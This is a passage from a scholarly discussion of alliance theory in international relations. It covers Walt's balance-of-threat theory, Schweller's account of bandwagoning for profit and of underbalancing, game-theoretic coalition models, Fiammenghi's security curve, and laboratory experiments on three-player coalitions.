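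Democracy is probably not the main explanation, since Stalin did not answer to voters and also left others to face Germany. But Walt's reply still leaves his theory with problems. Glenn Snyder points out that Walt counts the Nazi-Soviet pact and the alignment of several east European states with Germany as bandwagoning. Snyder concludes that the 1930s do not support the claim that balancing predominates, though he allows that the decade was hardly typical. And if Britain and France did wait for proof of what Hitler wanted, his army grew in the meantime and became harder to resist every year.

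The other critics looked at rulers' domestic problems. Deborah Larson argued that countries in similar positions do opposite things because rulers care most about staying in power. A shaky regime may join a great power because doing so stops the great power from subverting it, undercuts rivals at home and brings in money. Schweller replies that Walt's theory already predicts most of these cases, because Walt counts political cohesion as part of a state's strength, which makes a country with a shaky regime a weak state.

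The reply works for many cases but obscures how Walt and Larson disagree. Walt thinks a weak state yields because it can't stop a foreign army, while Larson thinks it yields because its rulers fear their own people. A large, well-armed country with an unpopular government would test the two explanations, since only Larson would expect it to yield. Iran in 1946 counts against her, though, because it resisted despite its fragile institutions.

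Steven David argued that a leader who faces both foreign and domestic enemies will appease the less dangerous ones to concentrate on the most dangerous, which he called *omnibalancing*. A leader may even join a hostile superpower because it is backing the enemies he fears most. David's examples are Egypt, which moved from the Soviet to the American side in the 1970s, and Ethiopia, which moved from the American side to the Soviet Union's, although the Soviet Union had been arming Somalia, Ethiopia's neighbour and enemy. He didn't consider either case bandwagoning, because neither government appeased its principal threat.

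Schweller finds this consistent with Walt's general argument that states balance against the greatest danger to their survival. Walt himself had observed that American aid helped Pakistan's ruling elite keep its position over rival ethnic groups, and so balance against threats at home as well as abroad. But the agreement is partly a matter of wording, because Walt's four components of threat describe foreign states. Proximity and industrial output are of little use for judging the risk of a coup. If states balance against dangers to the ruler, an outside observer has to assess the palace guard as well as the neighbours' armies, and can explain almost any alliance by pointing to some enemy.

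Jack Levy and Michael Barnett, who studied Egypt in the period 1962 to 1973, saw alliances as a way for poor governments to get money and weapons, which they could use against enemies at home and abroad. Walt had tested whether aid determines alliances and found little sign that it does. India fits his finding, since after 1962 it bought arms from both superpowers without joining either. But even if aid seldom determines alliances, governments may still care about it, and a frightened government with two possible protectors may well choose the more generous one.

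None of these critics had surveyed as many alliances as Walt or offered a complete theory to replace his, which is largely why Schweller judged him the winner of this debate. (Schweller's own objection was that Walt had looked only at threatened states.)

### Judging intentions before the alliance forms

Walt's theory explains little if the only evidence that a government felt threatened is that it joined an alliance. This problem is greatest with intentions, because they are harder to observe before an alliance forms than distances, budgets and numbers of tanks.

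Turkey declared war on Germany only in 1945, and whether this counts as balancing depends on how historians interpret its motives. Walt says Turkey was balancing against Russia, because by then the Turks were more worried about Russia than about Germany and wanted British or American support. He may be right, and historians of Turkey have said similar things, but the declaration alone doesn't prove it.

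Governments' statements about a threat are also unreliable evidence of how threatened they feel. In the early Cold War, the French executive director of the World Bank remarked that the Communists were doing Europe a great service, because fear of them had led the Americans to help. He added that Europe must keep up the "Communist scare". A historian who took European warnings at face value would overestimate how afraid Europeans were.

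Snyder also objects to Walt's definition, under which an imbalance of threat exists when the most threatening side is significantly more dangerous than the next. Snyder finds it odd to call a defender dangerous at all, and objects that "dangerous" conflates what a side can do with what it is resolved to do. Walt's general defence is that threat is hard to measure, but so is power. That is true, but people who disagree about a component of power such as steel output can at least check the figures.

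The evidence for Walt's theory is stronger where hostile acts came before the alliance. Soviet troops stayed in Iran, and Moscow asked Turkey for a share in the Straits, before either country had an American alliance. A researcher could have recorded both as signs of aggressive intent without knowing what Iran and Turkey would do next. Similarly, Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru expected a conciliatory policy to keep China friendly, and India turned to the superpowers for arms on a large scale only after China attacked. India's view of China's intentions changed before it sought those arms, as the theory requires, though nobody using the theory in 1955 could have forecast that change.

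Assessments written at the time are another source of evidence, but they don't always support Walt. On 1 January 1907, before Britain's agreement with Russia, Eyre Crowe of the British Foreign Office wrote a long memorandum on Germany. He considered whether the Germans were deliberately seeking dominance or only drifting without a plan. He concluded that Britain did not need to decide, because a Germany supreme on land and at sea would be just as dangerous either way. That argument rests on Germany's power rather than its intentions, so it fits Waltz's theory better than Walt's.

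### A benign leader and an aggressive one

If two leading states are equally powerful, Walt expects the one that seems more aggressive to meet earlier and wider resistance. The aggressive state's opponents may keep recruiting allies even after they have become the stronger side, though its weak neighbours may yield if nobody will defend them. A leader that seems benign can keep its allies and even gain new ones, and Walt later used this to explain why so few states balanced against the United States after the Cold War. In Waltz's theory a leader can do little about the opposition its strength provokes, but in Walt's it can reduce that opposition by keeping its forces defensive and leaving its neighbours alone.

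If states balance against threat, a state that wants to dominate the others has a good reason to seem harmless until it is ready. Walt warned in his 1985 article that states endanger their survival if they fail to curb a potential hegemon before it becomes too strong. A leading state's aims or government can change much faster than other countries can raise an army. If those countries wait for hostile intentions to show, they may be too weak to resist and have no allies left, and Walt expects states to give in under those conditions.

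## Schweller's argument that states join the winner for gain

Walt's theory does not cover states that join a rising power because they want something from it, as Hungary did in the late 1930s. Hungary had lost most of its territory after the First World War and wanted it back. After the Munich agreement of 1938, Germany and Italy made Czechoslovakia give Hungary a broad strip of southern Slovakia. When Hitler broke up the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, he let Hungary take Ruthenia, in the east. Hungary joined Germany's Anti-Comintern Pact, left the League of Nations and brought its foreign policy into line with Hitler's.

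Schweller thinks governments like Hungary's have been common. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, he argues that states balance to avoid losing what they have, but usually bandwagon to get something they lack. A state need not feel threatened to bandwagon, and it expects to sacrifice little by doing so. Balancing requires spending money and perhaps losing lives. Since most governments would rather avoid that, he expects bandwagoning to be more common than Waltz and Walt suggest.

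If Schweller is right, balancing and bandwagoning are not opposites. He says the opposite of balancing is aggression, because satisfied states balance only after an aggressor has put pressure on them. He calls bandwagoning for profit "predatory buck-passing". An ordinary buck-passer leaves the defence to others, while a state seeking profit leaves the attack to the leader and then takes a share of the gains.

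Schweller probably understates how much a state risks when it joins the likely winner. Italy joined Germany for gain and lost the war. Schweller explains that Italy suffered because Germany's side became the weaker one once the United States was fighting. That is true, but Mussolini did not know in June 1940 that this would happen.

### States that Walt and Waltz leave out

Walt studied only threatened countries. Schweller shows why this matters with an image from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers, who remarked that almost anyone in a burning house will run for the exit. People in other houses may behave differently. A harder test would examine whether states that nobody directly threatened still opposed an aggressor to protect their long-term security.

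Other scholars left out the same states. Eric Labs ranked bandwagoning last among small states' choices, but he had excluded states that joined to share in a conquest. Van Evera thought bandwagoning was rare. He supported sending American troops to the Gulf in 1990 partly because Syria, Jordan, Yemen and Lebanon might succumb to Iraq if it seized the Gulf states. Schweller takes this as a prediction of bandwagoning, but Van Evera could answer that a country may succumb because its neighbour is too strong, without choosing to change sides.

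Schweller also finds a status-quo bias in Waltz, who wrote that the first concern of states is to maintain their positions in the system. This describes a satisfied state well, but a revisionist state has to gain on the others, which an even balance of power prevents. In 1940 the British ambassador in Moscow, Sir Stafford Cripps, urged Stalin to help restore the European balance. Stalin replied that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would do all he could to prevent its return.

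Waltz had also claimed that states are safer and more appreciated on the weaker side, but Mussolini expected the reverse. In 1936 Hitler told Count Ciano, Italy's foreign minister, that any future change in the Mediterranean must favour Italy, whereas Britain and France stood in the way of Italian expansion there.

Schweller concludes that governments choose allies mainly because their goals are compatible. Satisfied states join the side that defends the existing order, even when it is the stronger side, and dissatisfied states join a rising revisionist. His argument explains western Europe's long alliance with the United States about as well as Walt's theory does. But dissatisfied states have to think about safety too. Germany invaded the Soviet Union the year after Stalin turned Cripps down, and Stalin then needed allies against Germany as badly as Britain did.

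### Four kinds of bandwagoning

Schweller uses the term *jackal bandwagoning* for a weaker revisionist state following a stronger one to share the spoils. The leader may not need the follower's help and may only want to keep it out of an opposing coalition. Hitler encouraged Italy, the Soviet Union, Japan, Hungary and Bulgaria to take territory in this way, and by 1941 he controlled most of Europe. Jackal bandwagoning upsets the existing order because each success brings the leader more followers.

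States *pile on* when they join a war whose outcome already looks settled. Some want a share of the spoils, as Stalin did when he attacked Japan in 1945. Others fear that the victors will punish them for staying out. Piling on makes the system more stable if the winners are defending the existing order. Schweller also mentions Romania, which joined the Allies in 1916 after a Russian victory over Austria-Hungary, but the war was far from settled then, and German and allied troops took Bucharest before the end of the year.

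Governments may also join a side because they think it represents the *wave of the future*. Many poor countries saw communism this way during the Cold War, and Schweller believes that Sputnik, the first satellite, won over more of them than Soviet military pressure could. Japan's turn to Germany in 1940, when "Don't miss the bus" was a catchphrase there, combined this motive with greed. The German victories that May impressed the Japanese public and left the French and Dutch colonies in South-East Asia vulnerable.

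In *contagion*, an outside event starts a chain reaction among closely linked countries, as Acheson feared would happen if Greece became communist. The reaction can also be peaceful. When Schweller wrote, soon after the 1993 accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, Jordan, Syria and Lebanon were reportedly seeking similar agreements. Jordan signed a peace treaty in 1994, but Syria and Lebanon did not.

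Waves and contagion can stabilise or destabilise the system, depending on what spreads. They also stretch the idea of bandwagoning far. Schweller counts the spread of liberal democracy in 1989 as bandwagoning and compares it to the decolonisation of the 1950s and 1960s. But a country can hold free elections without joining a side, and most colonies that became independent were leaving a stronger state. Jackals and latecomers to a war fit the ordinary meaning much better, and his argument about gain rests mainly on them.

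### What a state would pay to gain and to keep

Schweller proposes a theory, *balance of interests*, to replace Waltz's and Walt's. Let *x* be how much a state would sacrifice to gain what it wants, and *y* how much it would sacrifice to defend what it has. Its interest is *x* − *y*. A negative result means the state values the status quo more than revision, and a positive one means the reverse. Schweller sorts states into four classes, which he names after animals. The numbers below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are invented to show how the classes differ.

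| Class | Would pay to gain (*x*) | Would pay to keep (*y*) | *x* − *y* | Usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 1 | 9 | −8 | Balances, or passes the buck |
| Lamb | 1 | 2 | −1 | Appeases, follows a trend or keeps its distance |
| Jackal | 8 | 6 | 2 | Joins a leader for a share |
| Wolf | 10 | 1 | 9 | Attacks, at great risk to itself |

Lions are satisfied great powers. They bear most of the burden of stopping an aggressor, because only a great power can defeat another, but they will leave it to others if they can. Wolves want what they lack so much that they will risk destruction to get it. Schweller puts Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler in this class. Other states bandwagon with wolves, so wolves do not bandwagon themselves.

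Jackals also want more, but they have something to lose, so they let a stronger state take the risks. They may follow a wolf or a lion, whichever is about to win. Lambs will not sacrifice much for anything. Some give in to the wolf, while others keep away from its current victims and hope that it will tire, lose its allies or provoke a great power before the wolf attacks them.

The subtraction hides the size of the two numbers. A state whose willingness to sacrifice is 9 for gains and 10 for keeping what it has also scores −1, like the lamb, yet it would fight hard for both. The classes therefore depend on *x* and *y* separately, and Schweller gives no method for measuring either. He also describes lambs as weak, because they lack resources or because their people are divided or distrust their rulers. His list of lambs in the 1930s includes Austria, Czechoslovakia and France. France had one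 of the largest armies in Europe, so only its domestic politics can explain its place on the list.

Schweller judges the stability of the whole system by comparing the strength of the satisfied states with that of the revisionist ones. If the satisfied states are far stronger, the system is stable, even if power is divided unevenly among them. After 1815 all the great powers accepted the peace settlement and managed their disputes together in the Concert of Europe. He thinks the older rivalry returned with the Crimean War, when France no longer accepted the settlement. Waltz's theory cannot easily explain either change, because Europe was anarchic throughout.

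### Louis XIV buys support against the Dutch

Louis XIV prepared for his war against the Dutch Republic by paying other rulers to help him or stay out. In 1668 England, Sweden and the Dutch had formed the Triple Alliance to stop his conquests in the Spanish Netherlands, much as Waltz would expect. Within four years Louis had drawn England and Sweden away from the Dutch.

Schweller reports that in the Treaty of Dover of June 1670, Charles II of England agreed to a joint attack in exchange for £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary. Sweden changed sides in April 1672. French subsidies won over several German rulers, including the Archbishop-Elector of Cologne and the Bishop of Münster. Emperor Leopold I of Austria, who had made a secret treaty with Louis in 1668 to divide Spain's possessions, signed a neutrality agreement in November 1671. Under the 1668 treaty, Louis gave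 up his claim to the Spanish crown, and France was to receive the Southern Netherlands, Franche-Comté, Naples and Sicily, among other lands.

Charles is the best evidence here for the profit motive. The Channel protected England from the French army, so he had little need to side with France for safety. The German rulers lived much closer to France, and some of them may have taken the money partly because refusing it looked dangerous.

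Most of this support did not last. England made peace with the Dutch in 1674, and by then Spain and the emperor were both fighting France. Schweller instead stresses that Louis fought all his enemies and still dictated the peace of Nijmegen in 1679, after which one statesman called France "the arbiter of Europe". But the Dutch Republic survived, and Louis took his main gains from Spain. The money gave him freedom to act at the start of the war, but it did not stop a coalition from forming once he had shown how he would use that freedom.

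### Napoleon attacks his own followers

Napoleon also used rewards. In a treaty of August 1805 he promised to take every opportunity to increase the "power and splendour" of Bavaria's ruling house, and Bavaria promised him 20,000 troops. When he created the Confederation of the Rhine in 1806 as a counterweight to Prussia and Austria, he enlarged Bavaria, Baden, Württemberg and Hesse-Darmstadt with land taken from their tiny neighbours.

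Napoleon made a larger offer to Tsar Alexander I at Tilsit in 1807, just after beating the Russian army at Friedland. According to Schweller, he offered Russia control over Finland and European Turkey and encouraged it to expand in Asia. In return, Alexander agreed to join the Continental System, Napoleon's embargo on British trade, and to press Denmark and Sweden to do the same. When France and Austria went to war in 1809, Alexander could have held the balance between them, but he let Napoleon win and take most of Austria's possessions in Italy, Illyria and Germany.

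Prussia wanted a similar bargain. Its foreign minister, Karl von Hardenberg, advised Alexander at Tilsit to propose a three-way alliance that would fight England and redraw the map of Europe. Napoleon refused. He took a third of Prussia's territory and nearly half its subjects, and kept garrisons there until it paid an indemnity. He left the amount open, so the troops could stay as long as he liked.

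Napoleon had made Spain an ally too, but in 1808 he put his brother on its throne, and in 1812 he invaded Russia. Prussia and Austria joined Russia and Britain against him in 1813, and by February 1814 the allied armies were twice the size of his. Schweller argues that this coalition would never have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his own allies and neutral states. In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, John Vasquez (1997) quotes the historian Paul Schroeder, who wrote that the other states "resisted because France kept on attacking them."

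The argument is persuasive for Spain and Prussia. Russia is a less clear case, because Alexander found the embargo expensive and opened his ports to neutral ships at the end of 1810. By 1812 the alliance was failing, partly because joining Napoleon had cost Russia more than it expected.

These events count against Waltz's prediction, since several states joined the stronger side. But they support his reasoning, because the governments that joined Napoleon took the risk Waltz described, and some badly misjudged it.

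Hitler repeated the mistake. He had kept his opponents apart by sharing territory with the Soviet Union and others, then attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declared war on the United States in December. Both leaders created the coalitions that defeated them. It is unclear whether either man could have stopped. Napoleon said that "only conquest can enable me to hold my position". A leader who rewards followers with conquered land needs new victims, and may eventually have only his followers left to attack.

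### The dispute over the evidence

Vasquez fairly objects that Schweller's review of European history is cursory and that his broad definition of bandwagoning makes it look more common. Schweller's cases are also as one-sided as Walt's, because he picked out states that joined a winner. Neither set of cases can show how often states in general balance or bandwagon. To find that out, a historian would have to decide which states to count before looking at what they did.

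Vasquez also thinks Schweller has made realism impossible to refute, because realists can now claim support whether states balance against power, balance against threats, or bandwagon. Schweller (1997), in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, answered that states have historically both balanced and bandwagoned, so the useful question is under what conditions they do each. Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, argued that Vasquez had mistaken healthy disagreement among realists for a sign of decay.

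Schweller and Walt have the stronger argument here, because each of their theories can be proved wrong even if realism as a whole cannot. Schweller's balance-of-interests theory would be wrong if dissatisfied states regularly refused a share of a rising revisionist state's gains and joined its opponents instead. To test this, a researcher would first have to identify the dissatisfied states using evidence other than which side they chose.

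Walt still held, in the Saltzman Institute's *Third Annual Kenneth N. Waltz Lecture in International Relations*, that prudent states "bandwagon only rarely". But his tests cannot support his broader claim, which Schweller quotes, that balancing "predominates in international politics".

The hardest problem for Schweller's argument is that governments often want gain and safety at once. The Elector of Baden said he allied with Napoleon because renewed war threatened the independence of the German states. The historian R. B. Mowat dismissed this as an excuse, since Baden had gained a lot of territory with French help in 1802–03 and hoped for more. Both motives could be real, because a small state next to France might want land partly to make itself harder to conquer. Schweller accepts that jackals may follow a predator to grow strong enough to resist it later. The territory Stalin gained in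 eastern Europe in 1939–40 also put more distance between Moscow and the German army.

Motin's recent book, *Bandwagoning in International Relations*, tries to separate the motives by distinguishing full alignment with a potential hegemon from accommodation for survival and accommodation for profit. Its publisher, Vernon Press, reports that Motin found few cases of any of the three among the neighbours of China and Russia. All the states that bandwagoned had quarrels with other rivals and little American help. This suggests they were short of protection, though a government in that position may also ask for rewards.

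### Threatened states that do too little

In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller (2004) turned to *underbalancing*, his term for when states should balance but don't. A state underbalances if it fails to recognise a dangerous threat, chooses not to react, or reacts weakly. His 2006 book of the same title explains underbalancing by four domestic political factors: whether leaders agree about the threat, whether they are united among themselves, whether society is cohesive, and whether the government is in danger of losing power. He tests this explanation on Britain and France between the world wars, France from 1877 to 1913, and the war of 1864–70 between Paraguay and three of its neighbours.

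Divided governments underbalance most. Arming requires taxes and conscripts, and an alliance may require a concession to a country that one faction hates. If half the cabinet thinks another enemy is worse, or fears that a call for sacrifice will bring the government down, the cabinet will agree on less than the danger requires. This differs from buck-passing, which a united government may choose because another state can stop the aggressor. The book's definition of underbalancing, as quoted in R. McKay Stangler's review, requires that the aggressor be "dangerous and unappeasable" and that the state's own efforts be essential to stopping it.

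That definition is easier to apply in hindsight. Historians who call Hitler unappeasable know what he did later, but British ministers in 1936 disagreed about whether concessions would satisfy him. Schweller's view of the 1930s seems to have changed. In 1994 he accepted Walt's answer to Kaufman, which rested on Hitler's unclear intentions. His later theory places much more weight on domestic divisions in Britain and France. Both could have mattered, since divided leaders have more to disagree about when an adversary's intentions are unclear.

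Underbalancing helps a rising power even if nobody joins it. A leader can win over the jackals with rewards and face only weak resistance from states that have good reason to oppose it.

### A leader that shares its gains

Schweller's theory implies that a leader can keep a coalition from forming against it by rewarding dissatisfied states and leaving satisfied ones alone. Force works less well because, Schweller warns, a state coerced into following will become a treacherous ally and leave at the first opportunity.

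The leader has to divide the gains in a way its partners accept. In 1500 France and Spain secretly agreed to take Naples from its king. They succeeded, but then quarrelled over the spoils and fought each other in Italy, on and off, for nearly sixty years. If the leader rewards its partners with another country's land, it also gives that country a reason to resist. Money and trade are safer rewards, as long as the leader can afford them.

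A dominant state's partners must also believe that it won't turn on them later. Walt notes that members of a balancing alliance have their own reasons to stay in it, whereas a dominant state has to give something up to make its promises credible. Making them credible gets harder as its lead grows, because it needs its partners less.

Even a leader that keeps its promises may lose followers who joined it for gain. Napoleon had rewarded Bavaria generously and never attacked it after 1805, but Bavaria joined the coalition against him in October 1813, as his position weakened.

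## Coalition models and the laboratory games that test them

When Bavaria abandoned Napoleon in 1813, it had to judge what he could still offer, how likely he was to lose, and how many other states would keep fighting him. Game theorists build simplified versions of this choice so they can change one condition at a time and see when a follower would switch sides.

### A leader and two followers

In this invented example, a leader has strength L, two followers have strength 30 each, and the prize is worth 100. Each follower must either oppose the leader or join it. Each side wins with probability proportional to the square of its strength. Followers who win together split the prize equally, and one who wins alone keeps all of it. Opposing the leader costs a follower 5, whether it wins or loses. A follower that joins receives 15, which the leader has promised in advance.

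Suppose L is 50. If both followers oppose the leader, they have a combined strength of 60 and win with probability 60² / (60² + 50²), or 59 per cent. Each can expect half of 59, less the 5 it loses by fighting, or about 24.5, so neither has reason to join the leader for 15. But if one follower has already joined, the other faces a combined strength of 80. It would win only 12 per cent of the time and could expect about 7.3, so it should join too. Both "all oppose" and "all join" are therefore stable, although the followers do better if they both oppose.

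The table repeats the calculation for other leaders. Its last two columns show how likely the other follower must be to oppose the leader before opposing is worthwhile. One column assumes followers trust the leader's promise completely, and the other assumes they value it at only 7.5.

| Leader's strength | Payoff from opposing together | Payoff from opposing alone | Confidence needed if the promise is worth 15 | Confidence needed if it is worth 7.5 |
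|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29.6 | 10.5 | 23% | None |
| 50 | 24.5 | 7.3 | 45% | 1% |
| 60 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 67% | 17% |
| 70 | 16.2 | 3.3 | 91% | 33% |
| 80 | 13.0 | 1.9 | Joining is always better | 50% |

When the leader's relative strength is above about 73, a follower does better by joining the leader, even if it is certain of the other follower's help. Well below that level, a stronger leader already means that the followers need more confidence in each other. At 70, they would still gain by opposing the leader together, but each must be more than 90 per cent sure of the other's help, so the coalition can fail even though both would benefit from it.

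Trust in the leader's promises can matter as much as its strength. If a follower thinks there is an even chance that the leader will pay nothing, it should value the promise at 7.5, which raises the limit from about 73 to about 104. Two distrustful followers could then sensibly oppose a leader with a strength of 80, a third more than their combined strength. The example holds the value of the promise fixed as the leader grows, although a stronger leader's promises should be harder to believe.

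In between, both results are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each follower expects the other to do. A leader can exploit this by negotiating with each follower separately and hinting that the other has already agreed. Followers can reassure each other by making commitments that would hurt them to break. In September 1914, for example, Britain, France and Russia promised publicly that none of them would make peace alone.

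All of this depends on the assumption that the chance of winning is proportional to the square of strength, which makes two followers fighting together four times as formidable as one. If the chance were proportional to strength, a follower facing a leader of 50 would expect about 22.3 whether the other follower helped it or joined the leader. It would oppose the leader either way, so its expectations about the other follower would not matter. The choice therefore also depends on how well allied forces combine. Two armies that can defend the same front gain more from an alliance than two that fight a thousand miles apart.

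### Waiting, hiding and fighting over the spoils

The followers in the example could only oppose or join, but a real state can also stand aside. Powell (1999), in *In the Shadow of Power*, formally models each of three responses to a threat: a state can shift its own resources into defence, seek a compromise, or ally with other states to draw on their resources. In the alliance model, one state attacks and another decides whether to join the attacker, help the victim or wait.

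In Powell's model, a state that joins the stronger side is more likely to win, but must then divide the gains with a partner that could beat it. Joining the weaker side makes winning less likely but gives the state a less dangerous partner. Waiting avoids the losses of fighting but may leave the state alone with the winner. Powell finds no general tendency to balance. The best choice depends on the balance of forces, the losses from fighting and how much armies gain by combining.

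The earlier numbers, which are not his, can illustrate his reasoning. In this example, the leader, still at 50, promises nothing and attacks one of the followers. The survivors keep fighting until one actor has everything, and fighting itself causes no losses. If the second follower joins the leader, the two win 88 per cent of the time, but the follower then beats the leader only 26 per cent of the time, so its overall chance of taking everything is 23 per cent. If it helps the victim, the pair win 59 per cent of the time and it then has an even chance against its partner, which gives it a 30 per cent chance overall. If it waits and fights the winner, its overall chance is 33 per cent.

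If the victim resists and the partners are certain to fight afterwards, joining the leader is the worst choice whenever the leader's strength exceeds 30. This matches Waltz's warning about aiding a dangerous partner. But a leader with a strength of 50 still does not face a coalition, because waiting is better than helping the victim. Helping becomes the better choice only when the leader's strength passes about 67, which fits Mearsheimer's view that states pass the buck until an aggressor has grown too strong for one of them to stop. The calculation also favors helping by assuming that the winner of the first fight enters the second at full strength. A winner with heavy losses would be easier to beat, which would make waiting even more attractive.

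A more recent model gives similar results for rivals inside a dictatorship. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three agents who share the spoils of office according to their power. One agent or a pair can start a fight, the outcome depends partly on chance, and the losing side is removed from power. Two agents may unite even though both foresee that they will turn on each other after winning. In other cases, two agents fight while the third stays out. Like states, a dictator's rivals have no court to protect them from one another, but a large country usually has time to recover from a defeat, while a minister can lose everything very quickly.

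States can therefore form a coalition even if they expect to quarrel later. Britain and the United States could fight Hitler alongside Stalin without believing that he would remain their ally.

A state that stays out may be waiting to fight the winner, or it may hope to go unnoticed. Ivan Savic and Zachary Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, call the second strategy *hiding*, and ask when states that don't balance will hide and when they will bandwagon. Both choices deprive the defenders of the state's forces, but bandwagoning also adds those forces to the challenger's. In the example, a follower who fights a leader of 50 alone wins 26 per cent of the time if the other follower hides and 12 per cent if the other follower joins the leader.

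A revisionist state welcomes that difference, because it wants the challenger to win and to change a great deal. A challenger with small ambitions offers it few spoils. A frightened state has a harder choice, because joining the challenger may make it safer now while making a dangerous neighbour's victory more likely. The motives for bandwagoning that Schweller and Walt describe thus lead to different predictions. Greedy states should be drawn to ambitious challengers, while frightened ones should join only if hiding looks unlikely to protect them.

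*The Foundations of Political Realism* (Poulshock, 2019) treats power as flowing through a network, in which agents can use their power to build one another up or tear one another down. It ranks the possible relations among three equally strong agents from the point of view of one of them. With Poulshock's settings, that agent does best when the other two attack each other, and tends to do worst when it is under attack itself. This supports the idea that standing aside can be attractive. But Poulshock picked the settings because they seemed to produce the behaviour he wanted, and his ranking assumes that no agent changes policy in response to another, so it cannot show whether a coalition would form.

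### Fiammenghi's security curve

The models so far deal with what a follower should do. Fiammenghi instead examines how a rising state's chance of survival (its security) depends on its share of the capabilities in the system (its power). He argues that as power grows, security rises, then falls, then rises again.

A weak state that grows stronger becomes a more useful ally, and its rivals find that the trouble of organising against it outweighs the danger it poses. Once its alliance is strong enough to deter attack, further growth does little for its partners and gives the state more control over them, so some leave. Neutral states start to choose sides because they worry that they will have to submit if one side wins outright. Fiammenghi calls the point at which extra power begins to reduce security the *security threshold*.

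If the state keeps growing unchecked, it may reach the *absolute security threshold*, beyond which no coalition could defeat it. Its rivals then stop balancing against it and start to bandwagon, and its security rises again. Waltz's theory covers the middle of this curve, where growth provokes opposition. Fiammenghi thinks scholars who expect a dominant state to bring stability are describing the far end of the curve, so they and Waltz can both be right about states at different levels of power.

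Fiammenghi measures the reaction by its effect on the leader's safety rather than by the number of states on each side. In 1809 Austria fought France almost alone, and many smaller states sided with Napoleon. But Austria, Britain and Russia could endanger France, and allies such as Denmark and Saxony could do little to protect it. Fiammenghi compares this measure to judging a firm by its profits rather than by the number of goods it sells.

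He also compares the same country at different times. He thinks France was most secure in 1739–40, when it was not overwhelmingly strong. In 1807 it was the strongest power but increasingly at risk. Germany was safer in 1887, at the centre of Bismarck's agreements, than in 1905 or 1908, when it was much stronger. The German comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because by 1905 Germany had also lost Bismarck, let his treaty with Russia lapse and begun to build a large battle fleet. Any of these changes could have reduced its security.

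Fiammenghi puts the security threshold at about a third of the system's military resources. He takes the figure from Jack Levy and William Thompson, who found that European land powers began to provoke balancing at around that level, and he calls it a first approximation. The absolute threshold should in principle be 50 per cent, since a leader with half the resources matches all the other states combined. He lowers it to about 45 per cent because coalitions are hard to form and maintain.

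These percentages cannot apply to every system. In a world of three equal states, each has a third of the strength and none is a leader. Fiammenghi accepts that the security threshold should be higher in a bipolar system. The worked example also suggests that followers may oppose a leader who has more than half of all strength. A leader with a strength of 73 has 55 per cent of the total, and one with 104 has 63 per cent. The followers keep opposing the leader because even a poor chance of winning can be worth more to them than the leader's promise. In Fiammenghi's account, followers stop once they can no longer win, but in practice nobody knows exactly when that is.

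Half of the total resources is also a threshold in *The Balance of Power* (1989), by Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose. The book models states that want to keep or increase their resources and will destroy a weaker state if they gain from it. A threatened state can save itself by forming a counter-coalition or by handing over resources until one state has exactly half of the total. Nobody can then defeat that state, and the others have to preserve one another, because any further loss would let it dominate them all.

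Glenn Snyder, reviewing the book in *Alliances, balance, and stability*, likens the counter-coalition to balancing and the transfer of resources to appeasement or a defensive kind of bandwagoning. But he knows of no case of states appeasing an aggressor by giving it half the power in the system. France's surrender in 1940 did not bring Germany close to half, and Snyder thinks the surrender of all western Europe would not have either. States usually appease an aggressor hoping to moderate its aims, whereas in the model they do it to make the aggressor strong enough to freeze the system.

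On Fiammenghi's curve, a rising state can either stop near the security threshold or try to get through the dangerous middle stretch to the absolute threshold. He thinks Britain stopped near the security threshold after 1815. It strengthened its position at sea and took little land in Europe, so it could work with France to restrain Russia in the 1830s and with Russia to restrain France in 1840. Fiammenghi notes that balancing fails if a state rises too fast for the others to organise, but his curve has no measure of time, so it cannot show how fast the state must rise. He also treats internal balancing as relatively ineffective, which leaves out rivals who catch up by building their own strength.

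### Three players and a board game

Unlike historians, experimenters can set the players' strengths. Theodore Caplow's *A Theory of Coalitions in the Triad* (1956) gave them an early theory to test. It assumes that players want to control as many others as possible and that the stronger partner in a coalition controls the weaker one. If players A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, any two can beat the third. B prefers C as a partner because B would control C, whereas A would control B. C would be the junior partner in either coalition, so it has no preference. Caplow therefore expected C to ally with either A or B.

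William Gamson's *A Theory of Coalition Formation* (1961) assumed instead that partners expect to divide the prize in proportion to the strength each contributes. If the prize is 100, C would get 33 with A but 40 with B, while B would get 43 with A but 60 with C, so B and C should choose each other. In general, Gamson expected players to form the winning coalition with the least total strength, since that gives each member the largest share.

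In *An Experimental Study of Coalitions in the Triad* (1957), Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff had thirty groups of three male students play a board game based on Parcheesi. On each throw of the die, every player moved forward by the number thrown times his strength, so the strongest was bound to win unless others combined against him. Two players could form a coalition at any time by agreeing how to split a prize of 100 points. Each group played three games with each of six sets of strengths, making 90 games per set.

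When players A, B and C had strengths of 4, 3 and 2, B and C united in about two-thirds of the games, and A and C in roughly a fifth. This fits Gamson's theory better than Caplow's, though Gamson knew the results when he published his. When the strengths were 3, 2 and 2, the two weaker players united in about seven in ten games. Both results resemble the behavior Waltz describes, in which secondary states flock to the weaker side.

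The experiment also included a hegemon, with strengths of 3, 1 and 1, so the two weak players could not win even together. In about two-thirds of these games, nobody formed a coalition. The weak players united in fewer than one game in ten. More often, one of them made a deal with the strong player, who did not need it to win. These results match what Fiammenghi's curve implies for a hegemon, although the weak players had little reason to resist because they had nothing to fear from the winner.

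Harold Kelley and John Arrowood argued in 1960 that the strengths of 4, 3 and 2 were partly an illusion. Any two players could beat the third, so all three had the same bargaining power and A's larger number gave it no advantage. When Kelley and Arrowood used a simpler game and let people play it many times, the two weaker players' tendency to unite faded. The students in the earlier experiment may have united against the number 4 rather than against a real advantage. Governments can make the same mistake if they judge a rival by a conspicuous measure, such as its number of battleships, that has little effect on whether it would win.

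The results also depended on who played. When Vinacke repeated the game with women in 1959, they were more inclined than the men to make agreements that included all three players and to divide the prize equally. An experimenter who had recruited only women might have concluded that people seldom ally against the strongest player. There is no reason to think that male undergraduates in the 1950s are a better guide than these women to how cabinets behave.

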